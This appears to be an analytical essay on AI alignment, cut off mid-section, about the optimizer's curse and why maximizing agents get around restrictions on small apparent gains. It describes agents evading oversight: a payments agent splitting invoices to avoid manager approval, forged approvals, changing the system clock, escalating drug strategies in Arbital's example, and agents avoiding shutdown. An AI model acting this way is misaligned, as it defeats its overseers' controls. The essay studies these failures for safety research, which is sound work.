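# The optimizer's curse and small apparent gains from getting around an AI's restrictions

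## The argument from small gains, and the estimates it depends on

Much of the theory of AI safety concerns an idealized agent called a *maximizer*. For each plan it considers, a maximizer computes an expected value, which is the average worth of the possible outcomes by the agent's own goal, weighted by their probabilities. It always takes the plan with the highest expected value. A *restriction* is any rule, barrier or safeguard that the agent's designers intend to keep it from acting in certain ways. According to a well-known argument, a maximizer will defeat a restriction whenever it expects any gain from doing so, however small, because even a slight advantage gives that plan the highest expected value.

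The argument depends on the agent's estimates, which contain errors. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes how anyone who always picks the option that looks best tends to pick one that looks better than it is. So some of the small gains that would lead a maximizer to get around a restriction may not exist. It isn't obvious whether this weakens the argument or makes the problem worse.

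### One more invoice

A firm might use a software agent to pay its suppliers. The agent's goal is to settle as many invoices as possible by the end of each working day. The finance department has added the restriction that a manager must approve any payment above 10,000 dollars before it goes out.

The agent's *ordinary plan*, the best plan that stays within the restriction, is to send the large invoices to the manager first thing in the morning and pay the small ones in the meantime. This settles 400 invoices and leaves two large ones waiting at the end of the day. A *circumvention plan* reaches the goal by getting around the restriction. Here, the agent could split each of the two remaining 12,000-dollar invoices into two payments of 6,000 dollars, which need no approval. Split payments sometimes cause trouble at the bank, so the agent makes an allowance for this and estimates the plan's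 value at 401 invoices.

A human clerk might decide that one more invoice isn't worth a quarrel with the finance department. A maximizer doesn't consider the quarrel separately, because the value it assigns to the plan, 401, already includes whatever weight, if any, its goal gives the quarrel. It picks the plan with the highest value however small the difference, so it chooses a plan worth 401 over one worth 400 just as surely as it would choose one worth 800.

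Now suppose the finance department finds out and forbids the agent to split an invoice into payments on the same day. The agent ranks its remaining plans, and the new top plan is likely to be a similar one, such as paying half today and half just after midnight. That might mean two fewer invoices paid today, but two more would be paid tomorrow morning without a wait. If the department forbids that too, the agent can ask the supplier to reissue the bill as two smaller ones.

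### Blocking one plan promotes the next

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, named this pattern on Arbital, a website for which he wrote many reference pages on AI alignment. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy* describes the general form, in which an agent's decision criterion ranks some plan X highest. The designers dislike X and add a penalty P that they think covers everything bad about it. The agent's next choice may then be X′, the plan most similar to X that does not trigger P. We should expect this similarity because plans close to X keep most of what made X score well.

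Arbital's example is an AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files and tells jokes. With more computing power, it gains the option of giving people heroin, so the programmers attach a 100-point penalty to that. The AI switches to cocaine. The programmers penalize every drug on the official schedules, and it starts planning research into a new one. Further penalties lead it to build a separate machine to do the drugging, then to pay humans to do it, then to plan an advertising campaign for voluntary use. After one more patch, it goes back to harmless favours and everything seems fine. Once it is too capable for anyone to edit against its will, it finds the option of altering human brains so that they flood themselves with their own opiates. Each patch worked on the options the AI had when the programmers wrote it, but the AI kept gaining new ones.

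Arbital gives three preconditions for the problem. First, the AI has to choose actions by their consequences, or at least run some search in which the criterion that favoured X also favours similar plans. Second, the domain has to be so rich that nobody can be sure of having described all the relevant neighbours. In tic-tac-toe, a designer who wants a program to stay out of the centre can check the other eight squares and confirm that none of them serves the same purpose. Nobody can check every alternative to heroin in the real world. Third, the designers must lack an exact statement of what they value. Chess is too complicated for human players to identify every winning move, but chess programs don't need endless patches because their programmers can say exactly which final positions count as a win.

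Paying invoices meets all of these conditions, even though it looks like a game with clear rules. There are many banks, dates, suppliers and ways to word a bill, and "proper oversight of large payments" has no definition as precise as that of checkmate.

As evidence for the pattern, Arbital cites people and firms, who often respond to a new law by doing something very close to their old practice that barely complies with the wording. It also acknowledges that law-abiding humans are poor analogies for mathematical algorithms. The case is therefore mostly a deduction from the preconditions, and it is about as strong as they are. In a comment on the same page, Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, found the reasoning sensible but took it as a reason to abandon a whole class of designs. He thought reasonable people were unlikely to build a system that maximizes something minus an ad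 hoc penalty, because such a design looked hopeless from the start. Yudkowsky suggested that they disagreed about whether advanced agents will "take the maximum of anything over a rich space". He expected that they would, and he guessed that Christiano expected otherwise because of approval agents, which choose actions according to how highly a human overseer would rate them. Yudkowsky bet that approval agents would turn out to maximize as well, once somebody filled in the details.

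The argument from small gains also depends on whether some part of the system picks the option with the highest estimated value. If no part does, an advantage of one invoice doesn't necessarily decide what the system does.

### Why not simply build a better barrier?

If an apparent gain of any size is enough for an agent to get around a barrier, and if closing one route leads it to the next best, then designers who rely on the barrier have to think of every route before the agent finds one. Yudkowsky advises them to avoid that contest. Arbital's *Non-adversarial principle* states that "By design, the human operators and the AGI should never come into conflict." (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly human breadth of ability or more.) Designers who don't want a system to act on the internet should first ask how to build one that would do nothing there even with a connection,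 and then leave it disconnected anyway. Arbital compares the disconnection to the containment shell of a nuclear plant, which engineers build in case the core melts down, even though their plans should not involve a meltdown.

The rule is based on the idea that designers are responsible for every computation they run. If a program searches for a way past them, they chose to run that search. At best, the search finds nothing and wastes some computing power, but it could also cover a class of strategies that none of them imagined. Arbital gives the example of a computer that sends mobile-phone signals by modulating its own memory accesses, but notes that this can't be a truly unexpected strategy because a person thought of it.

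Arbital's companion page *Directing, vs. limiting, vs. opposing* distinguishes three ways to keep an agent from unsafe behaviour. A *directed* agent has a goal that already favours the right behaviour. In the payments example, it would value the manager's oversight, so the splitting plan would score badly. A *limited* agent doesn't search the unsafe area, so it would never score the splitting plan. The rule about 10,000 dollars only *opposes* the agent, because it blocks something the agent would do if it could. The small-gain argument applies to restrictions of this kind. Yudkowsky (2017), in *The AI must tolerate your safety measures*, therefore asks how to keep each proposed safeguard from setting the agent and its programmers against each other.

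Nobody knows how to do this in general, and Arbital calls it a major open problem. A sufficiently capable agent that searches for ways to fetch coffee will by default also search for ways to avoid being switched off, since it can't fetch coffee when it is off. Changing the goal to prevent this tends to create another problem. If the designers give the agent a reason to want a shutdown button to exist, it also has a reason to keep anyone from pressing it. If they instead make it favour shutdown whenever humans want the button pressed, it has a reason to influence what humans want.

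*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) argues for training AI systems with absolute constraints, which forbid certain acts regardless of how much value they might produce. Part of its case is distrust of the AI's own estimates, since an AI that concludes that mass murder maximizes expected value is more likely to be severely misaligned than correct. The small-gain argument doesn't apply to acts that such a constraint plainly covers, but it does apply to acts just outside the constraint. For example, an absolute ban on unapproved payments above 10,000 dollars still permits two payments of 6,000.

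### True values and estimates

So far the splitting plan has had one number, 401. It needs two.

The *true value* of a plan, with the symbol μ, is what the plan would in fact be worth by the agent's own goal. Smith and Winkler take it to be the expected value that unlimited time, money and computing power would reveal, in a passage that Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, reprints. A real study might be a consulting job for 50,000 dollars, they write, where finding the true value might cost millions. They also acknowledge a complaint about the word "true": the figure still depends on the decision maker's state of information, so it is partly subjective. That seems harmless for present purposes, because all the argument needs is a standard that the agent's actual calculation can miss. (An agent may also have a goal that departs from what its designers value. That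 is a separate sort of error, and it leaves μ as it is.)

The *estimate*, m, is the value that the agent computes. It equals the true value plus an error ε:

m = μ + ε

Estimates have a *bias* if their errors don't average out to zero. For example, an agent that always forgets the bank's fee for split payments overrates every plan that uses them, so its estimates are biased upward. Estimates are unbiased if, across many plans with the same true value μ, they average μ, though individual estimates can still be far off. The *noise*, σ, is the standard deviation of the error ε, roughly the size of a typical miss. If unbiased estimates have a noise of 5 invoices and their errors follow a bell curve, about two in three fall within 5 invoices of the truth.

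A *prior* is what the agent, or someone studying it, believes about plans of a given kind before evaluating a particular one. It has a mean and a standard deviation τ. If records show that payment workarounds have settled 390 invoices a day on average, with a standard deviation of 10 across workarounds, then the prior mean is 390 and τ is 10. τ measures how much the plans really differ from one another, whereas σ is the standard deviation of the agent's errors in evaluating them.

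Write a subscript 0 for the ordinary plan and 1 for the circumvention plan. The *apparent gain* from circumvention is m₁ − m₀, the *true gain* is μ₁ − μ₀, and the errors connect them:

m₁ − m₀ = (μ₁ − μ₀) + (ε₁ − ε₀)

A maximizer gets around a restriction when the left-hand side is positive. People usually make the small-gain argument as if the last bracket were zero. That would be a fair simplification if the apparent gain were 200 invoices and the errors were two or three, but if the apparent gain is only one invoice, the last bracket could account for all of it.

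### Uncertain values and risky outcomes

People often call a plan "uncertain" when its result depends on chance. This dependence on chance is distinct from noise, and the two affect a maximizer quite differently.

Suppose the trouble at the bank is a fraud check. On most days the splitting plan settles 402 invoices, but on one day in 200 the bank freezes the firm's account and the total falls to 202. Freezes therefore lower the average by one invoice a day, to 401. The outcome on any given day is risky, but if one in 200 is the correct frequency, the estimate of 401 contains no error. A maximizer is *risk-neutral* about value as its own goal measures it, so it treats this plan the same as one that settles 401 invoices every day. If the firm especially wants to avoid frozen accounts, it can write a heavier penalty for them into the agent's goal. This changes the values, and the agent will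 then be risk-neutral about the new ones.

Now suppose the real frequency is one in 50. Freezes then reduce the daily average by four invoices, and the true value of splitting the invoices is 398. The agent still computes 401. If its figure of 400 for the ordinary plan is right, it sees a gain of one where the true gain is minus two, and it splits the invoices. Its mistake was in estimating the risk, and a correct estimate would have been enough to put the ordinary plan first.

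A commenter on Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) describes a set-up that isolates noise. Someone fills a box with gold coins, then rolls two dice and subtracts one result from the other. They add the difference to the real count and write the total on the box. With twenty-sided dice, the total can be off by up to 19 coins in either direction, with a standard deviation of about 8. Because the contents of the box are fixed, whoever takes it runs no risk in the gambler's sense, but they may still be badly wrong about what is inside. A lottery ticket with published odds is the opposite case, since the buyer can calculate its expected value to the cent and will almost certainly lose.

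A maximizer's estimate of the gain from circumvention already accounts for the risk as well as the maximizer can, so pointing out that circumvention is a gamble doesn't answer the small-gain argument. Errors in the estimate might matter, however, and they raise two questions. Are small apparent gains from circumvention spurious, meaning that the true gain is usually zero or negative? And does a maximizer choose circumvention plans more often than their true value warrants? A yes to the first question would not protect the restriction, because the agent acts on the apparent gain m and never sees the true gain μ. If it pursues spurious gains, the restriction fails and the agent's own goal is worse served too.

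## Why the option that looks best is usually overestimated

Suppose the ordinary plan and the splitting plan are each truly worth 400 invoices a day. The agent's estimate of each plan is equally likely to be 4 too high or 4 too low, and the two errors are independent. Neither estimate is biased. But the agent acts on the higher estimate, which is 404 three times out of four and 396 only when both estimates are too low. The higher estimate averages 402, so on average the agent expects two more invoices a day than it will get, whichever plan it picks.

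In the part of their paper that Ben-Haim reprints, Smith and Winkler use the same example with an unspecified amount in place of the 4. They also prove that the effect is general.

### The proof

Smith and Winkler's theorem in "The Optimizer's Curse" is about an agent that has an unbiased estimate of each option's value and picks the option with the highest estimate. On average, the chosen option's true value is no higher than its estimate, and usually lower.

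The proof compares two options. Call the chosen option c and the option that is truly best b. (They may be the same.) The agent chose c because its estimate was at least as high as any other, including b's:

m_c ≥ m_b

And since b is truly the best, c can't be worth more:

μ_c ≤ μ_b

Subtracting the second line from the first gives

m_c − μ_c ≥ m_b − μ_b

The left side is the amount by which the agent overestimates its choice, and the right side is the error in its estimate of b. Averaged over all the errors the agent might have made, the right side is zero, because the estimates are unbiased and b is the same option however they turn out. The left side must therefore average zero or more. Unbiased estimates don't prevent this overestimation because the errors affect which option becomes c, and an option is more likely to become c when its own error is positive.

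*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019), a blog post that goes through the same proof, adds that the average overestimate is zero only if the agent is certain to choose b despite the errors, and is otherwise positive.

The proof requires an unbiased estimate only for option b, so the theorem still holds for an agent that underrates every plan worse than b. The errors don't have to follow a bell curve or be independent, and some estimates can be noisier than others. However, the theorem gives only the direction of the effect. The size depends on how many options there are, how much they really differ, and whether their errors are related.

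### From three options to a thousand

Smith and Winkler's first example has three options, each with a true value of zero. The estimates are independent and unbiased, and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. An agent that picks the option with the highest estimate will expect a value of 0.85 on average, but the value it gets is always zero.

Of the three estimates, the highest averages +0.85, the middle one zero and the lowest −0.85. The errors cancel across the three options, but the agent acts only on the highest estimate. All three errors are negative one time in eight, so the agent overestimates its choice the other seven times.

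The overestimate grows in proportion to the noise in the estimates. If three plans are each worth 400 invoices and the noise has a standard deviation of 5, the highest estimate averages about 404.2.

For a larger number of options n, we can work out the average from the distribution of the highest estimate. Let Φ(x) be the probability that a single estimate falls below x, and φ(x) the bell curve itself. All n estimates fall below x with probability Φ(x)ⁿ. Differentiating this gives the density of the highest one, so its average is

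E[highest] = ∫ x · n Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx

As Ben-Haim explains, the factor n Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ reweights the original curve. It is below 1 for low values of x and above 1 for high ones, which shifts the distribution to the right. With three options, the factor passes 1 at about the 58th percentile. With 1,000 options, it passes 1 at about the 99.3rd, so nearly all of the weight goes to estimates that would be rare for a single option.

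For most n, the integral has to be evaluated by computer. John D. Cook's *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives a few lines of code for this, and the formula gives 3.24 for 1,000 options. The figure for 100 options follows from *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, which gives 5.015 as the average distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws. Because the curve is symmetric, the highest draw is on average half that distance above the mean.

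| Options, all equally good | Average overestimate of the chosen one, in units of noise | The same in invoices, with a noise of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 7.7 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 12.5 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 16.2 |

The overestimate grows slowly as the number of options increases, because large errors become rare very quickly under a bell curve. Going from 10 options to 100 adds 0.97 times the noise, and going from 100 to 1,000 adds only 0.73 times. About one estimate in 44 is too high by more than twice the noise, one in 741 by more than three times, and one in 31,600 by more than four times. An agent therefore needs about 17 times as many options to expect one error beyond three times the noise as to expect one beyond twice, and another 43 times as many to expect one beyond four times. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*, which compares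 methods for computing these averages, gives √(2 ln n) as a simple upper bound for n options and reports an average of only about 6.45 for ten billion options.

So if a more powerful agent considers a million times as many plans, its overestimate of the one that looks best doesn't become a million times larger. This assumes the errors follow a bell curve. If extreme errors became rare more slowly, the overestimate would grow faster.

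Even if the overestimate grows slowly with the number of plans, it can matter for a restriction, because there may be many more ways around the restriction than ways to work within it. Suppose the payments agent finds 10 permitted plans and 1,000 circumvention plans, all truly worth 400 invoices, and its estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 5. On average, the highest estimate is 407.7 among the permitted plans and 416.2 among the circumvention plans. Circumvention therefore appears to gain 8.5 invoices on average, though the true gain is zero. Each of the 1,010 plans is equally likely to have the highest estimate, so if the agent picks the plan with the highest estimate, it gets around the restriction about 99% of the time.

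### When some options really are better

Smith and Winkler describe equal true values as, in a sense, the worst case. If one option is far better than the others, the agent will nearly always choose it, whether its estimate is too high or too low, so the overestimate nearly disappears.

To measure this, Smith and Winkler gave three options the true values −Δ, 0 and +Δ, again with a noise of 1, and simulated the choice for various values of Δ. The figures in the original paper were wrong, and Smith and Winkler replaced them in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007) after Tim Nieman pointed out the mistake. The old figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's lecture notes.

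| Separation Δ, in units of noise | Average overestimate as first published | Corrected | Chance of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1.0 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2.0 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3.0 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 98% |

The corrected figures give more reason to take the curse seriously. A quarter of the full effect remains when the options are two units of noise apart, where the old figures had it almost gone. When the options differ by less than half a unit, nearly the full effect remains, so small true differences between plans won't keep a maximizer from overestimating the one it picks.

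Smith and Winkler say only that their simulation model contained an error. Judging by the numbers, they seem to have compared the winning estimate with the true value of the *best* option instead of the option the agent chose. When Δ = 1, the winning estimate averages 1.22 and the best option is worth 1, which gives the old figure of 0.22. But the agent sometimes chooses a worse option, so the true value of its choice averages only 0.68. The corrected figure is therefore 1.22 − 0.68 = 0.54, of which 0.32 comes from choosing worse options.

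### When options share their errors

So far the errors in the estimates have been independent. Smith and Winkler expected estimates in real studies to share errors. For example, the estimates for several research strategies may all depend on one guess about whether the technology will work, and those for several oil field plans on one guess about how much oil is there.

Shared errors weaken the curse. In the example with two plans, suppose the two errors always have the same sign. The agent then sees two estimates of 404 half of the time and two of 396 the other half, so the higher estimate averages 400, which is correct. If the errors always have opposite signs, the agent sees a 404 every time, and the average overestimate is 4 invoices, compared with 2 when the errors are independent.

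If the options are equally good and their errors follow a bell curve, with the same correlation ρ between every pair, the figures in the first table are multiplied by √(1 − ρ). We can split each error into a part that all the options share and a part of its own. The shared part raises or lowers every estimate equally, so only the separate parts affect which estimate is highest. Their standard deviation is σ√(1 − ρ). At a correlation of 0.75, the figures in the table halve.

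Many of the 1,000 circumvention plans would be variations on splitting an invoice, and would depend on the same guess about how often the bank objects. If their errors have a correlation of 0.75, while the 10 permitted plans still have independent errors, the highest estimate among the circumvention plans averages 408.1 invoices instead of 416.2. The average apparent gain falls from 8.5 invoices to about 0.4. Picking the best of a thousand near-copies of one idea inflates the estimate much less, on average, than picking the best of a thousand different ideas. On any particular day, though, the guess about the bank may be wrong in the direction that favours splitting, which makes the splitting plans as a group look better than the ordinary plan.

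### Oil leases and investment projects

People noticed a similar effect in auctions before Smith and Winkler named this one. In 1971, Ed Capen, Robert Clapp and William Campbell, three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield, published an article on bidding for drilling rights. According to AAPG Explorer's *Bid Winners Can Face 'Curse'*, the company had once won everything it bid on in a sale, which strained its budget for a couple of years, and the engineers had to prevent a repeat. They claimed that oil companies were earning unexpectedly low returns on offshore leases because of what they called the *winner's curse*.

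A tract of seabed holds the same amount of oil whichever company drills it, but each company has to estimate that amount. Even if the estimates are right on average, the company with the most optimistic one tends to bid highest and win. Thaler (1988) suggests a classroom version in which students bid for a jar of coins. He writes that the average bid will very likely be well below the jar's value and the winning bid above it.

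The winner's curse in auctions is mathematically similar, but it involves many people estimating the value of one object, whereas the optimizer's curse needs only one agent estimating the value of many. A sensible bidder competing against rivals can lower its bid to allow for the effect. Whether real bidders fail to do so is an empirical question, and Kagel and Levin (2002) write in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse* that economists have often hotly debated whether the winner's curse exists. The optimizer's curse isn't disputed in the same way, because it is a theorem about estimates taken at face value.

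The version without rivals appeared in corporate finance. As Rasmusen (1992) recounts, Brown observed in 1974 that a firm's estimates for the projects it adopts will look over-optimistic, because it doesn't adopt the projects with low estimates. A finance director who checks only completed projects might conclude that the analysts are biased, even though selection alone would produce the same record. In 1984, Harrison and March studied the gap between what a decision maker expects and what happens, which they called *postdecision surprise*. Smith and Winkler, who cite both works, wrote for professional decision analysts and thought the curse might partly explain why executives are sceptical of analysts' recommendations.

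The statistician Andrew Gelman came to the problem separately. In his blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026), he recalls "Evaluation of multilevel decision trees", a paper he published in 2007 with Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu. It concerned decision trees in which chance determines the situation and someone then chooses between two actions. An analyst who values the whole tree by averaging the higher estimate from each situation will overestimate it. Averaging over more situations doesn't help, because each choice pushes the average upward. Gelman considers Smith and Winkler's paper the better of the two.

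### Disappointment and bad choices

According to Gelman, the optimizer's curse is that the optimizer's forecast of the results is too optimistic, "not that the optimizer is making bad decisions." The theorem doesn't imply that an agent would do better with its second-ranked option or a more modest one.

In the example with three options and Δ = 1, the agent expects 1.22 on average but gets 0.68, so it is regularly disappointed. It still does much better than an agent that chose at random, which would get zero on average, and it picks the best option 73% of the time.

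If all the estimates are equally noisy and the agent knows nothing else about the options, the highest estimate is still the best pick. Suppose the estimates are 401 for splitting the invoices and 400 for the ordinary plan, and the errors in both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5. Suppose we also know that one plan is truly worth 402 and the other 398, but not which is which. These estimates are about 1.17 times as likely if splitting is the better plan as if it is the worse one, so splitting has about a 54% chance of being better.

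An agent can even remove the disappointment without changing its choice. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* describes an agent with two independent, unbiased estimates of each option. It chooses the option with the highest estimate in the first set, then uses the second set to forecast that option's value. Because the agent didn't use the second estimate to choose the option, the forecast is right on average. The agent still chooses the same option it would have chosen with only the first set.

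Smith and Winkler's remedy, which combines each estimate with a prior, can change which option is chosen. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* says an option with a high estimate and high confidence may overtake one with a higher estimate but less confidence. If the options are otherwise alike, he expects their ranking to stay the same, and he thinks the practical lesson is about budgeting.

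The finance department could budget in the same way. If it knows the agent picked its plan from a long list of equally noisy estimates, it should expect the agent to split the invoices, but it should expect fewer than 401 of them by the end of the day.

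## Why very uncertain plans are chosen too often

A "very uncertain" plan here is one with a noisy estimate, not one with a risky outcome. When an agent's estimates are all equally noisy, it expects too much from the plan it chooses, but it still picks the one most likely to be the best. If some estimates are much noisier than others, the agent tends to choose a plan with a noisy estimate, and it may regularly pass over a better plan for a worse one.

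### One worse plan with a noisier estimate

Suppose a smaller firm uses the same kind of payments agent. The agent's ordinary plan is truly worth 100 invoices a day, and splitting invoices is truly worth 98 because it causes trouble at the bank. Under either plan, the daily total varies with a standard deviation of 10. The agent estimates each plan's value by averaging the totals from the days it used that plan. It has used the ordinary plan for 100 days, so the standard error of that estimate is 10/√100 = 1. It has split invoices on only four days, so the standard error of that estimate is 10/√4 = 5.

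Let the subscripts O and C stand for the ordinary plan and the circumvention plan. The agent splits invoices when m_C − m_O is positive. On average, this difference equals the true gain, μ_C − μ_O. The variances of independent errors add up, so its standard deviation is √(σ_C² + σ_O²). If the errors follow a bell curve, the difference does too, and the probability that the circumvention plan looks better is

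P(m_C > m_O) = Φ((μ_C − μ_O)/√(σ_C² + σ_O²))

In the example, this is Φ(−2/√26), or about 35%. If both estimates had a noise of 1, it would be about 8%.

We can also work out how good the splitting plan looks on the occasions when the agent chooses it. The average of a bell curve above zero gives

−2 + √26 × φ(0.39)/Φ(−0.39) ≈ 3.4

So the agent expects to gain 3.4 invoices a day but loses 2. Nearly all of this 5.4 discrepancy comes from the noisier estimate, the one for splitting, which is on average 5.2 too high on these occasions. The estimate for the ordinary plan is on average only 0.2 too low.

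Noise in either plan's estimate affects the result in the same way, so the agent would still make the wrong choice 35% of the time if it had split invoices for 100 days and followed the ordinary plan for four. With only one rival plan, the probability of a wrong choice stays below one half however large the noise becomes, as long as the circumvention plan is truly worse.

### Ten ways around the restriction

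An agent with several noisy estimates of circumvention plans can end up choosing one of those plans most of the time. Suppose the agent finds ten ways to get around the approval rule, each truly worth 98 invoices, and estimates each with an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 5. The agent gets around the rule if any one of the ten errors is large enough. If the estimate for the ordinary plan is x, the estimates for all ten circumvention plans fall below x with probability Φ((x − 98)/5)¹⁰. Averaged over the possible values of x, this probability is only about 2%, so the agent chooses a circumvention plan about 98% of the time.

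| Circumvention plans considered | Chance that the agent chooses one | Average apparent gain when it does | Average true value of the agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 3.4 | 99.3 |
| 2 | 57% | 3.7 | 98.9 |
| 10 | 98% | 5.8 | 98.0 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 10.5 | 98.0 |

The last column shows that the agent does worse as it thinks of more plans. If it had never thought of splitting an invoice, it would get 100 a day. Smith and Winkler proved that an agent like this should expect disappointment, but here the agent also gets less than it could have.

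The number of circumvention plans matters so much here because their estimates are noisy. Each circumvention plan's estimate has about a one in six chance of reaching 103, while the ordinary plan's estimate almost never does, because the agent knows that plan well. If the ten circumvention estimates had a noise of 1 and the ordinary plan's estimate had a noise of 5, the agent would choose a circumvention plan only about 46% of the time. If all eleven had a noise of 1, it would do so about 34% of the time.

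Noisy estimates can still lead to the right choice. If each of the ten circumvention plans were truly worth 102, the agent would choose one of them almost every time, and it would be right. But it also chooses one almost every time when doing so is a mistake, so its choice is very weak evidence that it is right.

*A normative theory of luck* (Liu and Tsay, 2023) recounts how the organization theorist James March found the same pattern in a 1991 model of competing firms. Each firm's performance is drawn from a bell curve with its own average and spread. With few competitors, a high average helps a firm finish first. As the number of competitors grows, the average matters less, and the winner is likely to be the firm with the widest spread. Choosing the plan with the highest estimate favors very uncertain plans in the same way. One difference is that March's firms do perform as well as their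 draws, at least once, whereas a plan with a lucky estimate was never as good as it looked.

An agent's search can also make the imbalance worse. If the agent looks for new plans similar to those that have scored well, a few lucky estimates for circumvention plans will lead it to look for more of them. The number of circumvention plans it considers will then grow, as in the table, from two to ten to a hundred.

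### What happens if the ten plans share an error

The 98% figure assumes that the ten errors are independent. If they all come from the same guess about the bank, either all ten estimates exceed the ordinary plan's or none do, and the chance of circumvention falls to 35%, the same as with one plan.

If the errors are partly shared, the result falls between those for independent and fully shared errors. With a correlation of 0.75 between any two of the ten errors, the agent chooses a circumvention plan about 65% of the time. Adding near-copies of one plan raises this rate only a little, just as it adds little to the overestimate. Adding a forged approval, a payment through a subsidiary and a change to the system's clock raises it more, because each depends on a different guess and so gives the agent another chance to be wrong.

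Banning one plan may not remove an error that affects the agent's estimates of several plans, though. If the agent is too optimistic about the bank and the finance department forbids one way of splitting invoices, the agent will overrate the next way for the same reason.

### How much worse can the chosen plan be?

In the payments example, the agent gives up only two invoices a day. Eliezer Yudkowsky offers a case with a much larger loss. An agent has ten possible actions. Five are worth 10 dollars each, with 2 dollars of noise in each estimate, and the other five are worth −20 dollars each, with 100 dollars of noise in each estimate. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the agent chooses a bad action about 90% of the time, because the highest of the five bad estimates averages about 96 dollars, while the highest of the five good ones averages about 12. It then loses 20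 dollars, when it could have earned 10 by choosing any good action or avoided the loss by doing nothing.

The noise in that example is enormous, but moderate noise can have a similar effect if there are enough options. Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, describes a raffle whose winner chooses one prize. One prize is a book truly worth 10, which the winner estimates with a noise of 1. All the others are widgets truly worth 1, which the winner estimates with a noise of 4. If there is only one widget, the book looks better more than 98% of the time. With about 55 widgets, the winner is as likely to take a widget as the book. With 1,000 widgets, the winner takes a widget more than 99% of the time and gets 9 units less value than the book would have provided.

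Yudkowsky says a search through many options can still go well if the estimates are very precise, if most of their noise is shared, or if the best options are better than the rest by more than the uncertainty in the estimates. Otherwise, the agent needs a good prior over the options and has to know how noisy each estimate is. Turner's answer is that someone who knows this procedure works badly can decline to use it, which a maximizer that takes its estimates at face value doesn't do.

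### When the highest score is a bad sign

In the cases so far, an outside observer could tell which estimates were noisy. Denrell and Liu (2012) studied cases where the observer can't, in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. They studied people's performance, but the same reasoning applies to plans.

The model is a game of 50 rounds. A player's chance of winning a round depends partly on skill and partly on past success, as when a popular song gets more airtime and so becomes more popular. The effect of past success is large for some players and very small for others. An evaluator sees how many rounds each player has won but doesn't know how much past success contributed.

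The Independent's *Coming second place means you win in the end, according to scientist* reports that in the simulation of five million players, those who finished top were about five percentage points less skilled than some who finished further down. According to Liu and Tsay, the "second best" players, whose results are very good but not exceptional, have the highest expected skill.

A simplified version of the game shows why. Suppose half the players have a skill of 0.6 and half 0.4, where skill is the chance of winning a round without help from past success. In each group, half the players play 50 independent rounds. For the other half, the first round decides all the rest, so they win either all 50 rounds or none.

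Even a player with a skill of 0.6 has about one chance in 124 billion of winning 50 independent rounds in a row, so a perfect record of 50 wins almost certainly means that the first round decided the rest. The better players win that first round 60% of the time and the worse players 40%, so players with perfect records have an average skill of 0.52.

A record of 35 wins can come only from independent rounds, and a player with a skill of 0.6 is about 3,300 times as likely to achieve it as a player with a skill of 0.4. Players with 35 wins therefore have an average skill of almost exactly 0.6. An evaluator who wants the most skilled player should choose someone with 35 wins over someone with 50.

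The result depends on two assumptions. The first is that skill varies less than the influence of past success. If some players had a skill of 0.99, they would often win all 50 independent rounds, and a perfect record would be a good sign again. The second is that the evaluator doesn't know how much past success matters for each player. Denrell and Liu's later paper, *When Reinforcing Processes Generate an Outcome-Quality Dip*, points out that the mechanism doesn't apply where everyone knows that past success strongly influences later results. In the simplified game, if the first round decided everything for every player, 50 wins would still be some evidence of skill, though weak.

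Liu and Tsay describe some evidence from real careers, an analysis of 8,297 acts in the American Billboard 100 between 1980 and 2008. Acts that reached the top 20 could expect their next single to peak between 40 and 45, on average. Acts that had peaked between 22 and 30 had the highest predicted positions for their next single. This fits the model, although chart position isn't a measure of talent, and a record label might promote a single differently when it follows a huge hit.

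For an agent choosing among plans, the noise in an estimate has the same role as past success in the game. Suppose the true values of a large set of plans average 100, with a standard deviation of 3. The noise has a standard deviation of 1 in half of the estimates and 10 in the other half, and the agent can't tell which are which. If the true values and the noise follow bell curves, a plan with an estimate of 105 is worth about 102.5 on average, because about half of such estimates are the accurate kind. A plan with an estimate of 110 is worth only about 101.1 on average, because about 97% of such estimates are the noisy kind. An agent that picks the highest estimate would choose the second plan over the first, even though it is worth less on average.

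A very large apparent gain from getting around a restriction can be worse evidence of a real gain than a moderate one, if the large figure is more likely to come from a bad estimate. This doesn't happen when the errors follow a bell curve and every estimate is equally noisy, because a higher estimate then always indicates a higher expected value. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Denrell and Fang, 2010) shows something related about forecasters, which is that correctly predicting an extreme event, such as a big hit, can be a sign of poor judgment. This can happen when people with erratic judgment make extreme predictions more often, so they also make more of the few that come true.

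Repeating the selection doesn't always help. In *When More Selection is Worse*, Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017) simulated 50 firms whose performance was their skill (0 or 1) plus luck. In every period, new firms replaced the 10% that performed worst. When luck followed a bell curve, the share of skilled firms kept rising. When extreme luck was much more common and each firm kept its luck for life, the share rose at first, then fell back towards its starting level of 50%. This decline disappeared if firms drew new luck in every period. A payments agent that rechecks its best plan with fresh data is like the firms that draw new luck, but one that only repeats the calculation with the same wrong guess about the bank will approve the plan every time.

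### Are circumvention plans really noisier?

Noise leads a maximizer to get around restrictions too often only if the plans for getting around them are the ones with noisy estimates. There are several reasons to expect that they are, though these come from general arguments rather than measurements of real agents.

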